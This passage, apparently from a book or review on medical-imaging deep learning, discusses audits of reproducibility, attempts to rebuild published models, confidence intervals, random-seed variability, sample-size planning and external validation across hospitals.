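In *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* (2020), Renard, Guedria and colleagues checked 23 papers from about 2014 to 2017 for the details another team would need to reproduce the work.

| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Share of the data used for training | 83% |
| Method of adjusting the parameters | 83% |
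| Whether there was a tuning set | 57% |
| Size of each adjustment (learning rate) | 57% |
| Whether the team used augmentation | 35% |
| Number of images per training step (batch size) | 35% |
| Source code | 17% |
| Enough to reproduce the work | 9% |

These figures are old, and all 23 papers came from one section of an earlier review. The 35% for augmentation also understates its use, because it counts only papers that used the term. Of the other 15 papers, 12 trained on small patches cut from each image, which Renard and colleagues treat as a form of augmentation. The remaining three left it unclear whether they had used any augmentation.

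In *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis*, Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers from the *Journal of Digital Imaging* published between January 2020 and January 2022. More than half described their augmentation in words, and more than half gave the learning rate and the number of epochs. Few identified which images were in which set, or gave the random seed, a number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices and would let someone recreate the split. Four papers (5%) shared their code, although the abstract gives the number as five. The journal specialises in this kind of research, so the results may not hold for other journals.

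The figure for augmentation is better than in Renard's audit, which may reflect progress, but the two audits cover different kinds of papers and used different criteria. More recently, Tupper and Gagné examined 165 studies that trained networks on ten public ultrasound datasets and classed 85 as using no augmentation. Some of those 85 may have used it without reporting it, and there is no way to tell from the published papers.

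Recent audits have mostly counted how many studies share code, rather than how many describe their settings. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined deep-learning studies in five leading radiology journals. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review, covered cervical cancer. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to screen papers on all kinds of medical prediction models, including those that don't use images. An older audit, *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues, 2022), covered every full paper at a specialist conference over five years.

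| Audit | Papers | Share with code |
|---|---|---|
| Simkó and colleagues | 316 conference papers, 2018–2022 | 29.8% in 2018, 74.5% in 2022 |
| Lee and colleagues | 113 journal papers, 2022 | 22.1% (code for training) |
| *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* | 153 papers on cervical cancer | 3.9% |
| Sounack and colleagues | 3,967 papers up to August 2025 | 12.2% overall, 15.8% in 2025 |

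*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) also found a gap between conferences and journals when it searched health-AI papers for links to code. The share with a link had risen at conferences but had hardly changed among articles in PubMed, the main index of medical journals, where it was still under 20%. However, *Position* (2026), which covers five large conferences on general machine learning and computer vision, reports a recent drop in the share of accepted papers with code.

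Sounack and colleagues included only papers that cite TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, two reporting guidelines for prediction models. Researchers who cite a guideline probably take more care than average, so the true rate across the field may be lower.

### Rebuilding models from their papers

The most direct way to test whether a description is complete is to build the model from it. Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* for three algorithms that detect breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. One had won the Camelyon 16 contest, the second led the rankings of its successor, Camelyon 17, and the third, by Liu and others, had the best published result on the Camelyon 16 slides. The team could use the same slides, which were public, but relied on the papers and their supplements for the method.

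All three algorithms cut each slide into patches, score every patch for cancer, assemble the scores into a map of the slide and use the map to make a diagnosis. The papers described the networks fairly well but gave much less detail about how the data were prepared, so Fell and colleagues had to guess repeatedly.

| Algorithm | Missing or unclear | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon 16 winner | Division of slides into training and tuning sets | 80:20, as in the paper by Liu and others |
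| Camelyon 16 winner | Angles of the random rotations | 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees |
| Camelyon 16 winner | Patch width, which was 256 pixels in one account and 224 in another | Cut patches at 256, then crop to 224 |
| Camelyon 17 leader | Method of matching colours between slides | Skip this step |
| Camelyon 17 leader | Number of wrongly flagged healthy patches added for a second round of training | The 45,000 with the highest scores, out of 450,000 |
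| Liu and others | When to stop training | Keep the version with the best tuning accuracy, which came at the second epoch |

The rebuilt models mostly performed far worse than the originals. In the next table, the lesion score measures how well an algorithm finds individual tumours without raising false alarms. Kappa measures agreement with the correct diagnosis for each patient, and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

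| Algorithm | Measure | Reported | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon 16 winner | AUC for slides, test set | 0.923 | 0.493 |
| Camelyon 16 winner | Lesion score, test set | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| Camelyon 17 leader | Accuracy for slides, tuning set | 92% | 55% |
| Camelyon 17 leader | Kappa for patients | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Liu and others | AUC for slides, tuning set | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Liu and others | AUC for slides, test set | 0.967 | 0.718 |
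| Liu and others | Lesion score, test set | 0.873 | 0.030 |

Some of these pairs may not be strictly comparable. For example, the reported kappa and the rebuilt one come from different sets of patients. The papers also often left it unclear which images a score referred to.

The low scores don't show that the original results were wrong. Fell and colleagues couldn't determine which omission caused which gap, because each step depends on the ones before it. Some of their guesses were probably poor. For instance, they left the final classifier of the Camelyon 16 winner on its software's default settings, although the software's documentation warns that these can lead to overfitting. They also couldn't rule out leakage in the originals, since none of the papers fully described how it split its data. Three algorithms are too few to represent the field. Fell and colleagues also cite Li and Chen,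 who rebuilt one algorithm for the same slides and found its results broadly reproducible.

Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, rebuilt the 2016 model by Gulshan and others for diabetic eye disease. Neither the original code nor the training photographs were public, so they trained on photographs from a Kaggle contest. These came from EyePACS, the American screening programme that had supplied many of the originals. Their model's AUC was 0.951 on test photographs from the same contest and 0.853 on Messidor-2, a public test collection that Gulshan and others had also used. The original study reported 0.99 on both of its test sets.

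Differences in the data could account for much of this gap. Eye specialists had regraded the original photographs, often several times each, whereas each Kaggle photograph had only one grade. The Messidor-2 grades were per patient, not per eye, so a healthy eye could be labelled diseased because the patient's other eye was. Gulshan's team also told Voets and colleagues that training on one source could lower AUC by up to 10 points, because the network adapts to that source's cameras and patients. Voets and colleagues add that either team may have made a mistake.

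Gulshan's group published its hyperparameters and augmentation settings in a later paper, after Voets and colleagues had first tried to replicate the original study. When Voets and colleagues retrained with those settings, their results "improved considerably". This doesn't show how much augmentation contributed, but it shows that the original paper had left out details that mattered. Other teams have since shown that deep learning can detect diabetic retinopathy, so the failure to match the original AUC of 0.99 doesn't refute the main finding.

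### What to record

| Detail | Example of a sufficient record |
|---|---|
| Each alteration, with its range and probability | Rotation by a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees, with a probability of 0.5 |
| The set that received it, and when | Training images only, altered afresh in each epoch |
| Cropping and resizing | Cropped to the retina, then resized to 299 by 299 pixels |
| Normalisation | Pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
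| Training | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and the rule for stopping |
| Random seeds | The seeds for the split, the network's starting values and the augmentation |
| Images in each set | A file that lists every image with a patient code and its set |
| Code and environment | A link to the exact version used, with the version of every software package and the type of processor |

Resizing is easy to overlook, but it may hide small lesions. Voets and colleagues shrank their photographs to 299 pixels across, following the original study, and suspected that an eye specialist would struggle to find such lesions at that size. A hospital using the network also has to preprocess images the same way the team did in testing, but papers in the 2023 audit by Moassefi and colleagues rarely described preprocessing separately for use after training.

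Fixing the random seed doesn't always make a training run repeatable. Renard and colleagues note that some calculations on graphics processors can give slightly different results each time. Results also vary from one seed to another, so a team should not report only its best run.

Not reporting which set received the altered images can change the meaning of a result. Rais, Amroune and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Medical Image Analysis through Geometric and Photometric transformations*, reported that augmentation raised a network's accuracy on skin lesions from 90.74% to 96.88%. They started with 240 malignant and 30 benign photographs and added altered copies of the benign ones to bring their number up to 240. They describe adding the copies to the training data but don't state in the text how many skin photographs were in the test set.

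The test set appears to have grown as well, judging by the percentages. A fifth of the original 270 photographs is 54, and 49 correct out of 54 is 90.74%. A fifth of the enlarged set of 480 is 96, and 93 correct out of 96 is 96.88%. If the team split the data this way, the second test set contained altered copies, and the two accuracies were measured on different test sets. The first accuracy was also unimpressive, since labelling all 270 original photographs malignant would have been correct for 240 of them, or 88.9%.

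Experts disagree on how much detail studies should report. Moassefi, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, asked a panel of 11 specialists to rate possible checklist items. The panel kept 26, including the type and range of each alteration to the images. It dropped three others: the images or random seed used for each data split, the method of setting the network's starting values, and the rule for stopping training early.

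The panel kept an item only if its content validity ratio was at least 0.59. The ratio is (*E* − *N*/2)/(*N*/2), where *E* is the number of experts who rate the item essential or relevant and *N* is the size of the panel. With 11 experts, an item needed nine votes, which give a ratio of 0.64, because eight give only 0.45. The item on images and seeds missed the threshold with seven votes, a ratio of 0.27, although a majority of the panel supported it.

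The list of images in each set is worth including despite that vote. A program can produce it in seconds, and readers could use it to check directly for the patient overlap and duplicates described in earlier sections. The stopping rule also seems worth a sentence, since it was one of the details Fell and colleagues had to guess.

### Whether code can replace a written description

Code contains settings that researchers leave out of the text because they forget them or think them too minor to mention. One paper in Renard's audit omitted the batch size, but its code included it. Fell and colleagues concluded that a paper detailed enough to rebuild the work from would be hard to read, and that the remaining details belong in supplements and published code.

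Much of the published code is not good enough to take over this role. Simkó and colleagues found 13 repositories (online folders of code) that were empty or had broken links. They scored each repository out of five for features such as documentation and a list of the software it needed. The average score was 3.3 in 2018 and 3.1 in 2022, so quality did not improve as sharing became much more common. Only 22% of the conference's papers came with public data, a list of software and training code, which was their minimum for calling a model repeatable. They did not run the code, so the share that works may be lower.

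Sounack and colleagues used a language model to assess 380 code repositories and found that only 21.6% specified versions of the software packages they needed. Of the 286 repositories whose programs involved random choices, 64.3% fixed the seeds. These percentages are approximate because the researchers found some errors when they checked the model's assessments against their own. The researchers also cite an attempt to rerun thousands of notebooks (files that mix code with notes) from biomedical papers, in which only 5.3% of the notebooks ran from start to finish.

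Other researchers usually can't recreate a model even with working training code, because they lack the images that trained it. Lee and colleagues argue that teams should also release the weights, which are the network's parameters after training, and the code that applies them to a new scan. Only 13 of their 113 studies had a usable model by this standard. They cite Weise and others as a good example, for publishing the weights of a model that estimates heart disease risk from chest X-rays, along with sample images and the code for preprocessing and prediction.

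Rerunning a study's code and getting the same figure shows only that the program is consistent. If its data split leaks information between the training and test sets, the program will reproduce the inflated accuracy every time, although someone reading the code may spot the leak, as happened in the case from Yagis and colleagues' list.

A paper still needs to describe what the code doesn't contain, such as how the hospital selected the patients, who labelled the images and how many versions of the network the team tried before choosing one. In addition, many doctors who read these papers can't read code. Simkó and colleagues say that publishing a repository doesn't excuse a team from describing its method properly in the paper.

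Some teams can't release their code, often for commercial reasons. The 2024 checklist is meant for them, and Moassefi, Singh and colleagues suggest that they publish pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps in ordinary language. Teams that can share their code may benefit from doing so. At the five conferences that *Position* covers, papers with public code had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without, although this may be because stronger research groups are more likely to share.

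## Sizing the test set and stating uncertainty

A study that tests too few patients can report a misleading figure, even if it splits its data by patient, augments only the training images and publishes every setting. If those patients happen to be easy cases, the network will score higher than it would on a more typical group. A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, and a confidence interval shows how large that effect could still be.

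### What a confidence interval shows

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the test results. If a team repeated the test on many fresh samples of patients and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value, meaning the network's accuracy on all patients of that kind. For a network that gets a share *p* of *n* patients right, a method published by Wilson in 1927 puts the two ends of the interval at

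(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

| Patients diagnosed correctly | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94% to 96% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A network that scores 95% on 20 test patients could still get almost a quarter of new patients wrong. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients.

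The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly with few patients. For 19 out of 20, it gives an interval of 85% to 105%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared this formula with Wilson's and several others on 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models per task. They fitted a distribution to each model's real results, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often each method's interval contained the known true value. For accuracy on ten cases, Wilson's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended, while the simple formula did poorly.

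They also studied 12 segmentation tasks and found that classification needs more test cases than segmentation. A confidence interval 0.1 wide typically required about 250 cases for classification but only about 50 for segmentation. A Dice score carries more information per patient because it combines thousands of pixels, whereas a diagnosis is either right or wrong.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were tested. If slices from the same brains are in both the training and test sets, testing on 10,000 slices will produce a very narrow interval around an inflated performance estimate.

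### Sensitivity depends on the diseased cases

Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so adding healthy patients doesn't make its estimate more precise. In the earlier hypothetical test set of 200 patients, sensitivity is 85% (34 of 40), with an interval from 71% to 93%, and specificity is 95% (152 of 160), with an interval from 90% to 97%. Adding 10,000 healthy patients would make the specificity interval very narrow but leave the sensitivity interval unchanged.

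*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 study of software that reads head CT scans for signs of stroke, included every eligible patient over twelve months instead of setting a sample size in advance. The team wanted to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points either way. With 201 confirmed cases of ischaemia (blocked blood supply), the interval ran from 52% to 66%, about 7 points either way. Most of the other measures met their targets.

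### Many images from few patients

Wilson's formula assumes that the test results are independent. Images of one patient resemble each other, so a network that misreads one of them will often misread the rest. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of images per patient and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike the results are within a patient, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. It comes from the variance of an average. The average of *m* independent results with variance σ² has variance σ²/*m*, but if every pair has correlation ρ, this grows to σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*.

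Suppose a test set has 200 images, ten from each of 20 patients, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 images carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent ones. If the network gets 190 of the 200 right, the interval is roughly 83% to 99%, rather than the 91% to 97% calculated by treating the images as independent. Adding more images of the same patients hardly helps, because as *m* grows, the effective number approaches a limit of the number of patients divided by ρ, which is 40 here.

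A team can estimate ρ from its own test results if it knows which images belong to which patient. Otherwise, it can try a range of plausible values. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* analysed hospital records instead of images, covering 1,813 admissions with no patient identifiers. The researchers tried up to three admissions per patient and values of ρ up to 0.5, and recorded the point at which each finding would stop being statistically significant. The same check would suit the repackaged image collections that have lost their patient codes.

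Bootstrapping by patient avoids having to estimate ρ at all. For the 20 patients above, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 patients at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of each patient drawn, and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

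*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* proposes this approach for radiology, arguing that chance determines which patients enter a study but not which lesions a given patient has. *Impact of Imaging Modality on AI-Based Detection of Incidental Maxillary Sinus Pathology*, a 2026 dental study, used it on 332 sinuses from 166 patients, and its main results had margins of error of 5 to 8 points.

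The bootstrap has weaknesses with small samples. If the network gets all 20 patients right, every redrawn sample also scores 100% and the interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 84%. In the comparison by André and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for the average Dice score of ten cases contained the true value only 88% to 89% of the time. They also warn against relying on the Python library SciPy's default bootstrap, which fails badly for medians. The plain percentile version described above was the most robust overall.

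### How published accuracy drifts upward

Luck is as likely to lower a small study's result as to raise it. Published results can still be too high on average, because teams tend to report their best attempt and journals tend to accept impressive results.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, measured how much chance alone can change a model's test accuracy. They used brain MRI scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression. A model trained and tested on the full dataset was right 61% of the time. They also tested a single trained model on many random groups of people. In groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and was at least 70% in 30% of the groups. In groups of 100, it ranged from 51% to 79%.

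Small training sets did not have this effect. Models trained on only 20 people and tested on 300 scored between 32% and 69%, so some were poor but none looked impressive. These models were simpler than deep networks, but chance affects results from a small test set in the same way for any classifier. When 49 teams competed on data from the same source, their results were between 60% and 65%, while many smaller published studies of depression had reported 80% or more.

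Selecting the best results inflates reported accuracy, especially when test sets are small. Suppose that the true accuracy is 61%, each team tests on 20 patients, and journals publish only accuracies of at least 70%. About 28% of teams would pass, and their published accuracies would average 74%. If each team instead tried ten versions of its model on the same 20 patients and kept the best, the average would be about 77% even if every result were published. The real gain would be smaller because the versions would share some mistakes, as in the earlier example of 40 versions. With 200 test patients and one version each, fewer than 1% of teams would reach 70%.

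Published brain-imaging studies show the pattern this would produce. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) combined 478 studies of Alzheimer's disease from six reviews and found that studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Flint and colleagues cite a similar analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu, which found correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

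Selection is probably only part of the explanation. Large studies often include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and small ones may have more leakage. These figures come mostly from studies of brain scans, many using older methods, so the size of the effect in other kinds of imaging is less certain.

Adjusting a method after seeing its cross-validation scores inflates those scores, because the folds then act as a tuning set. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer" and cite an experiment by Skocik and others in which this practice produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

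### Training the same network twice

Chance also affects training, because the random seed influences the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained five published systems without changing the training or test data. Each system was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks and should therefore vary less than a single network.

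| Task | Training runs | Measure | Difference between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting prostate cancer on MRI | 7 | AUC | 2.3% |
| Detecting pancreatic cancer on CT | 7 | AUC | 3.8% |
| Judging lung nodules on CT | 10 | AUC | 1.7% |
| Outlining the prostate on MRI | 7 | Dice | 1.9% |
| Outlining the pancreas on CT | 7 | Dice | 0.2% |

Bosma and colleagues then compared pairs of runs of the same system with a standard significance test, which resamples the test patients many times and counts how often one network beats the other. Because both runs used the same method, the test should have given a significant result in about 5% of comparisons. It gave one in 26 of 174 (15%). The test accounts for random variation in the choice of patients but not in training.

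They also estimated that, in a prostate MRI contest with closely bunched entries, the winner would have only a 38% chance of coming first again if every team retrained its system. This assumes that every entry varies as much as their own system did.

*Random effects during training* (2024) trained nnU-Net with 50 random seeds on each of three outlining tasks. On a single held-out test set, the seed with the best average Dice score was statistically significantly better than between 0% and 76% of the other seeds, depending on the task. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%. These percentages are not ordinary false-alarm rates, because the best of 50 seeds is an unusually strong candidate. But a researcher who runs a new method several times and publishes the best run is making the same kind of selection on a smaller scale.

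*A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (November 2026) reports an AUC of 0.961 in its main results table, the best of five seeds. The paper discloses this selection, lists all five results, and recommends their average, 0.934, as the figure to expect.

The main source of random variation can differ between measures. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) tested ways of finding flaws such as folds and pen marks on slides. The choice of test slides had the most influence on the overall F1 score, while the random seed had the most influence on the rate of false alarms on clean slides. One method's apparently significant advantage in false alarms disappeared once the researchers accounted for the seed.

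Whether a team needs to retrain depends on its claim. An interval based on the test patients is enough to describe one finished network, which is what a hospital will use. A team that says its *method* is better than another has to show that the advantage persists after retraining. Bosma and colleagues suggest running each method five to ten times and comparing the results with a permutation test, which checks how often randomly swapping the runs between the two methods would produce as large a gap. In their simulations, this test gave false alarms 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The drawback is the computing time, as one of their larger ensembles took about 180 hours on a graphics processor.

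### Claims to beat earlier methods

Most papers omit the confidence intervals readers need to judge small improvements. An early count, *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022), found 51 papers on segmenting 3D images in one leading journal, only three of which gave a confidence interval or standard error from an independent test set.

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and one gave confidence intervals. Of the papers that gave a standard deviation, 62% did not explain how they calculated it. This matters because "0.90 ± 0.05" can describe the spread between patients, cross-validation folds or training runs, none of which is a confidence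 interval.

The team then estimated the missing intervals. Calculating an interval for an average Dice score requires the number of test cases, the average and the standard deviation, and the papers usually omitted only the standard deviation. Using results from an earlier contest, the team fitted a curve that predicts the standard deviation from the average, and checked it against 56 other contests. For the 77 papers with enough information, the typical interval was 0.03 wide, three times the typical gap of 0.01 between the best and second-best methods. In 65% of the papers, the second-best score fell within the best method's interval.

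Such overlap does not prove that two methods are equally good. Both are tested on the same patients, so an unusually hard patient lowers both scores, and the effect partly cancels out when they are compared. A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), accounted for this when estimating the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the winner. It also added the classification papers from the same conference, for a total of 347 papers.

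| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that used a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Typical test set (median) | 500 images | 62 images |
| Typical lead over the second-best method (median) | 0.01 accuracy | 0.01 Dice |
| Papers with enough detail to analyse | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of those analysed | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

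More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods. The researchers estimate that supporting a lead of 0.01 would require a test set at least eight times the typical size in a classification study, and ten times in a segmentation study.

For 86% of the claims, the evidence in the paper leaves more than a 5% chance that the claim is false. This does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The estimates also depend on how often two methods fail on the same images, which papers hardly ever report. Suppose method A gets 450 of 500 images right and method B gets 445. If they never fail on the same image, A alone is right on 55 images and B alone on 50, and the formula gives a 31% chance that B is at least as good. If they fail together on 45 images, A alone is right on 10 and B alone on 5, and the chance falls to about 11%.

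For classification, the team assumed that both methods are right on 67% of images, or on the nearest possible percentage when the reported accuracies made 67% impossible. With accuracies near 90%, the nearest possible percentage implies that the methods never fail on the same image. That is unrealistic because some images are hard for every network, so the classification estimates are probably too high for the more accurate methods. The main conclusion seems more reliable than the exact percentages, because the chance in this example is above 5% under both assumptions and the researchers reached similar conclusions when they varied theirs.

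However, the estimates understate uncertainty because they leave out variation between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds this variation. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 across training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, even with an unlimited test set. A lead of 0.01 then leaves about a 24% chance that the other method is at least as good, and reducing that chance to 5% requires a lead of about 0.023.

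Real test sets add their own uncertainty, so Sanchez and colleagues conclude that leads need to exceed 0.03. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead in accuracy would not be enough. The analysis is a simulation, and the figure of 0.01 comes from studies with at most a few hundred test cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, which would lower the required lead.

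Varoquaux and Cheplygina looked at eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, each of which scored entries on one test set during the contest and on a hidden one at the end. In five, the typical change in score between the two test sets was larger than the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, scores fell by more than that gap on the hidden set, a sign of overfitting. Only two winners had a lead clearly larger than the noise.

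### Planning a test set

A team can work out how many patients it needs before it collects them. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for several measures and suggest aiming for a 95% interval no more than 0.1 wide. For sensitivity, the total number of patients is

*N* = *S*(1 − *S*) / (SE² × *φ*),

where *S* is the expected sensitivity, *φ* is the share of patients with the disease, and SE is the target width divided by 2 × 1.96.

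Suppose a team expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide. The standard error must then be 0.1/3.92, or 0.0255, and the team needs 0.9 × 0.1/0.0255², or 139, patients with the disease. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the team needs about 1,390 patients in all. By the same method, an expected specificity of 95% requires only 73 healthy patients, so the size of the study depends on the number of diseased patients needed.

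Clustering raises the number of images needed. If each diseased patient supplies two images and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, and the team needs 209 diseased images from 105 patients. The expected sensitivity is a guess, usually based on earlier studies, which may be too optimistic for the reasons given in the last few pages. Planning for a lower figure as well is safer. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, the same interval requires 246 diseased patients.

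Some teams choose a sample size to keep the lower end of the confidence interval above a minimum, rather than to achieve a certain interval width. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, a September 2026 study of early stomach cancer, based its calculation on an expected sensitivity of 85% and a lower end above 75%, which required 68 cancers of the target type. With only 68, the chance of getting a lower end above 75% would be about even, because the observed sensitivity is about as likely to fall below the expected figure as above it. The researchers set their target at 136 cancers.

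For a rare disease, a team may be unable to collect even 139 cases. Cross-validation then makes better use of the available patients, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds that it makes comparisons between methods considerably less noisy than a single split does. The team should still publish the wide interval, because cross-validation doesn't add patients.

Many studies do not appear to plan their sample size. Yu, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, reviewed 14 studies with between 20 and 3,750 patients, and none explained how it chose the number. Ten of the 14 gave the size of their test set. One had 2,468 patients, and the other nine had between 11 and 40. André and colleagues found that an interval 0.1 wide typically takes about 50 patients for this kind of task, more than any of those nine had.

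## Testing on data from other hospitals

A network can do well on thousands of new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and still do badly at another hospital. The second hospital may use different scanners, see different kinds of patients and define the disease differently. External validation measures the combined effect of these differences, but only for the hospitals tested.

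### What each kind of test shows

| Test | What differs from training | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Only the patients | The network can handle new patients from the same source |
| Later patients at the same hospital | The patients, and whatever the hospital has changed since | The network has coped with those changes |
| Another hospital | Usually the staff, the scanners and the kinds of patients referred | The network does not depend entirely on features of the first hospital |
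| Another country and make of scanner | Nearly everything except the disease | The network can cope with one very different setting |
| Prospective use | The network reads scans as they arrive, including poor ones | The network works under clinical conditions at that hospital |

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count a test on later patients at the same hospital as external validation. Under the stricter definition, which requires data from a new source, this test is internal, because a quirk of the hospital's scanner could improve the network's results in both periods.

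Readers have to check what a paper means by "external". Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, examined cancer prediction models, including those that don't use images. They classed 89 studies as having an external validation, but 32 of those made their test sets by splitting their data by date or place.

Some tests fall between two rows of the table. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, describe a network for Alzheimer's disease whose developers trained it on the first phase of ADNI, a large research programme, and tested it on the second, excluding people who took part in both. Chen and colleagues still do not regard this as a test of how the network would perform in routine care, and they note that research cohorts share conventions for taking and processing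 scans.

A prospective study at the training hospital checks how the network performs in daily work, but on a familiar scanner, so it is not simply a harder version of the other tests. Such a study can start in "silent mode", in which the software reads each new scan but doctors don't see the output. The team later compares that output with the final diagnosis. A live study can then measure whether doctors do better with the software than without it.

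Good results on stored images don't guarantee success in live use. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, cite Google Health's system for diabetic eye disease, which was highly accurate on stored data but ran into problems with image-taking conditions and patient throughput in clinics. They also cite software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy, which had improved detection scores. In a randomised trial in community practice, it did not improve detection of clinically important growths, and procedures took longer and produced more irrelevant findings.

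### Why performance changes between hospitals

The way a camera frames the image can affect a network's performance even when the patients stay the same. In *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2023) tested G-RISK, a network that scores photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma risk. Its training photographs came from one specialist centre, and the test used 149,455 photographs from 13 outside datasets.

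The cameras had different fields of view, so Hemelings and colleagues cropped every photograph to a 30-degree view centred on the optic disc. They also ran the network on differently framed versions of two datasets to see whether the framing mattered.

| Framing | AUC on REFUGE1 | AUC on part of AIROGS |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees, centred on the optic disc | 0.952 | 0.972 |
| Original 45 degrees, centred on the macula | 0.937 | 0.921 |
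| Extreme close-up of the optic nerve | 0.840 | 0.764 |

A hospital that installed the network without the cropping step would get worse results from the same eyes.

Differences between scanners can also lead a network to take the shortcut described earlier and recognise the source of an image instead of the disease. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When its makers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model, the urgency of the request and other hospital details, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

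Case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital sees, affects the AUC even if the network works exactly as before. A group that contains very ill and very healthy people is easier to rank than one in which everyone is borderline. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models that used patient records, not images. The median AUC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing on a more uniform group.

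Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, affects what proportion of alarms are correct. It rarely changes alone, because a hospital with more cases often has more severe ones too. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, also cited by Van Calster and colleagues, 26% of the tumours at specialist cancer centres were malignant, compared with 10% at other centres. The diagnostic models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

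Labelling rules can change a model's measured performance as much as a new scanner can. PAPILA, one of the 13 glaucoma datasets, has 244 participants, some of whom had only suspected glaucoma. On the same photographs and with the same scores, G-RISK's AUC was 0.924 when Hemelings and colleagues counted the suspected cases as healthy and 0.813 when they counted them as glaucoma. The abstract's AUC range for the public datasets, 0.854 to 0.988, leaves out the lower PAPILA result.

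Doctors who follow the same rules may still disagree. In an experiment cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. If the experts at two hospitals differ this much, a network trained on one hospital's diagnoses will seem to make mistakes at the other.

### How far results fall

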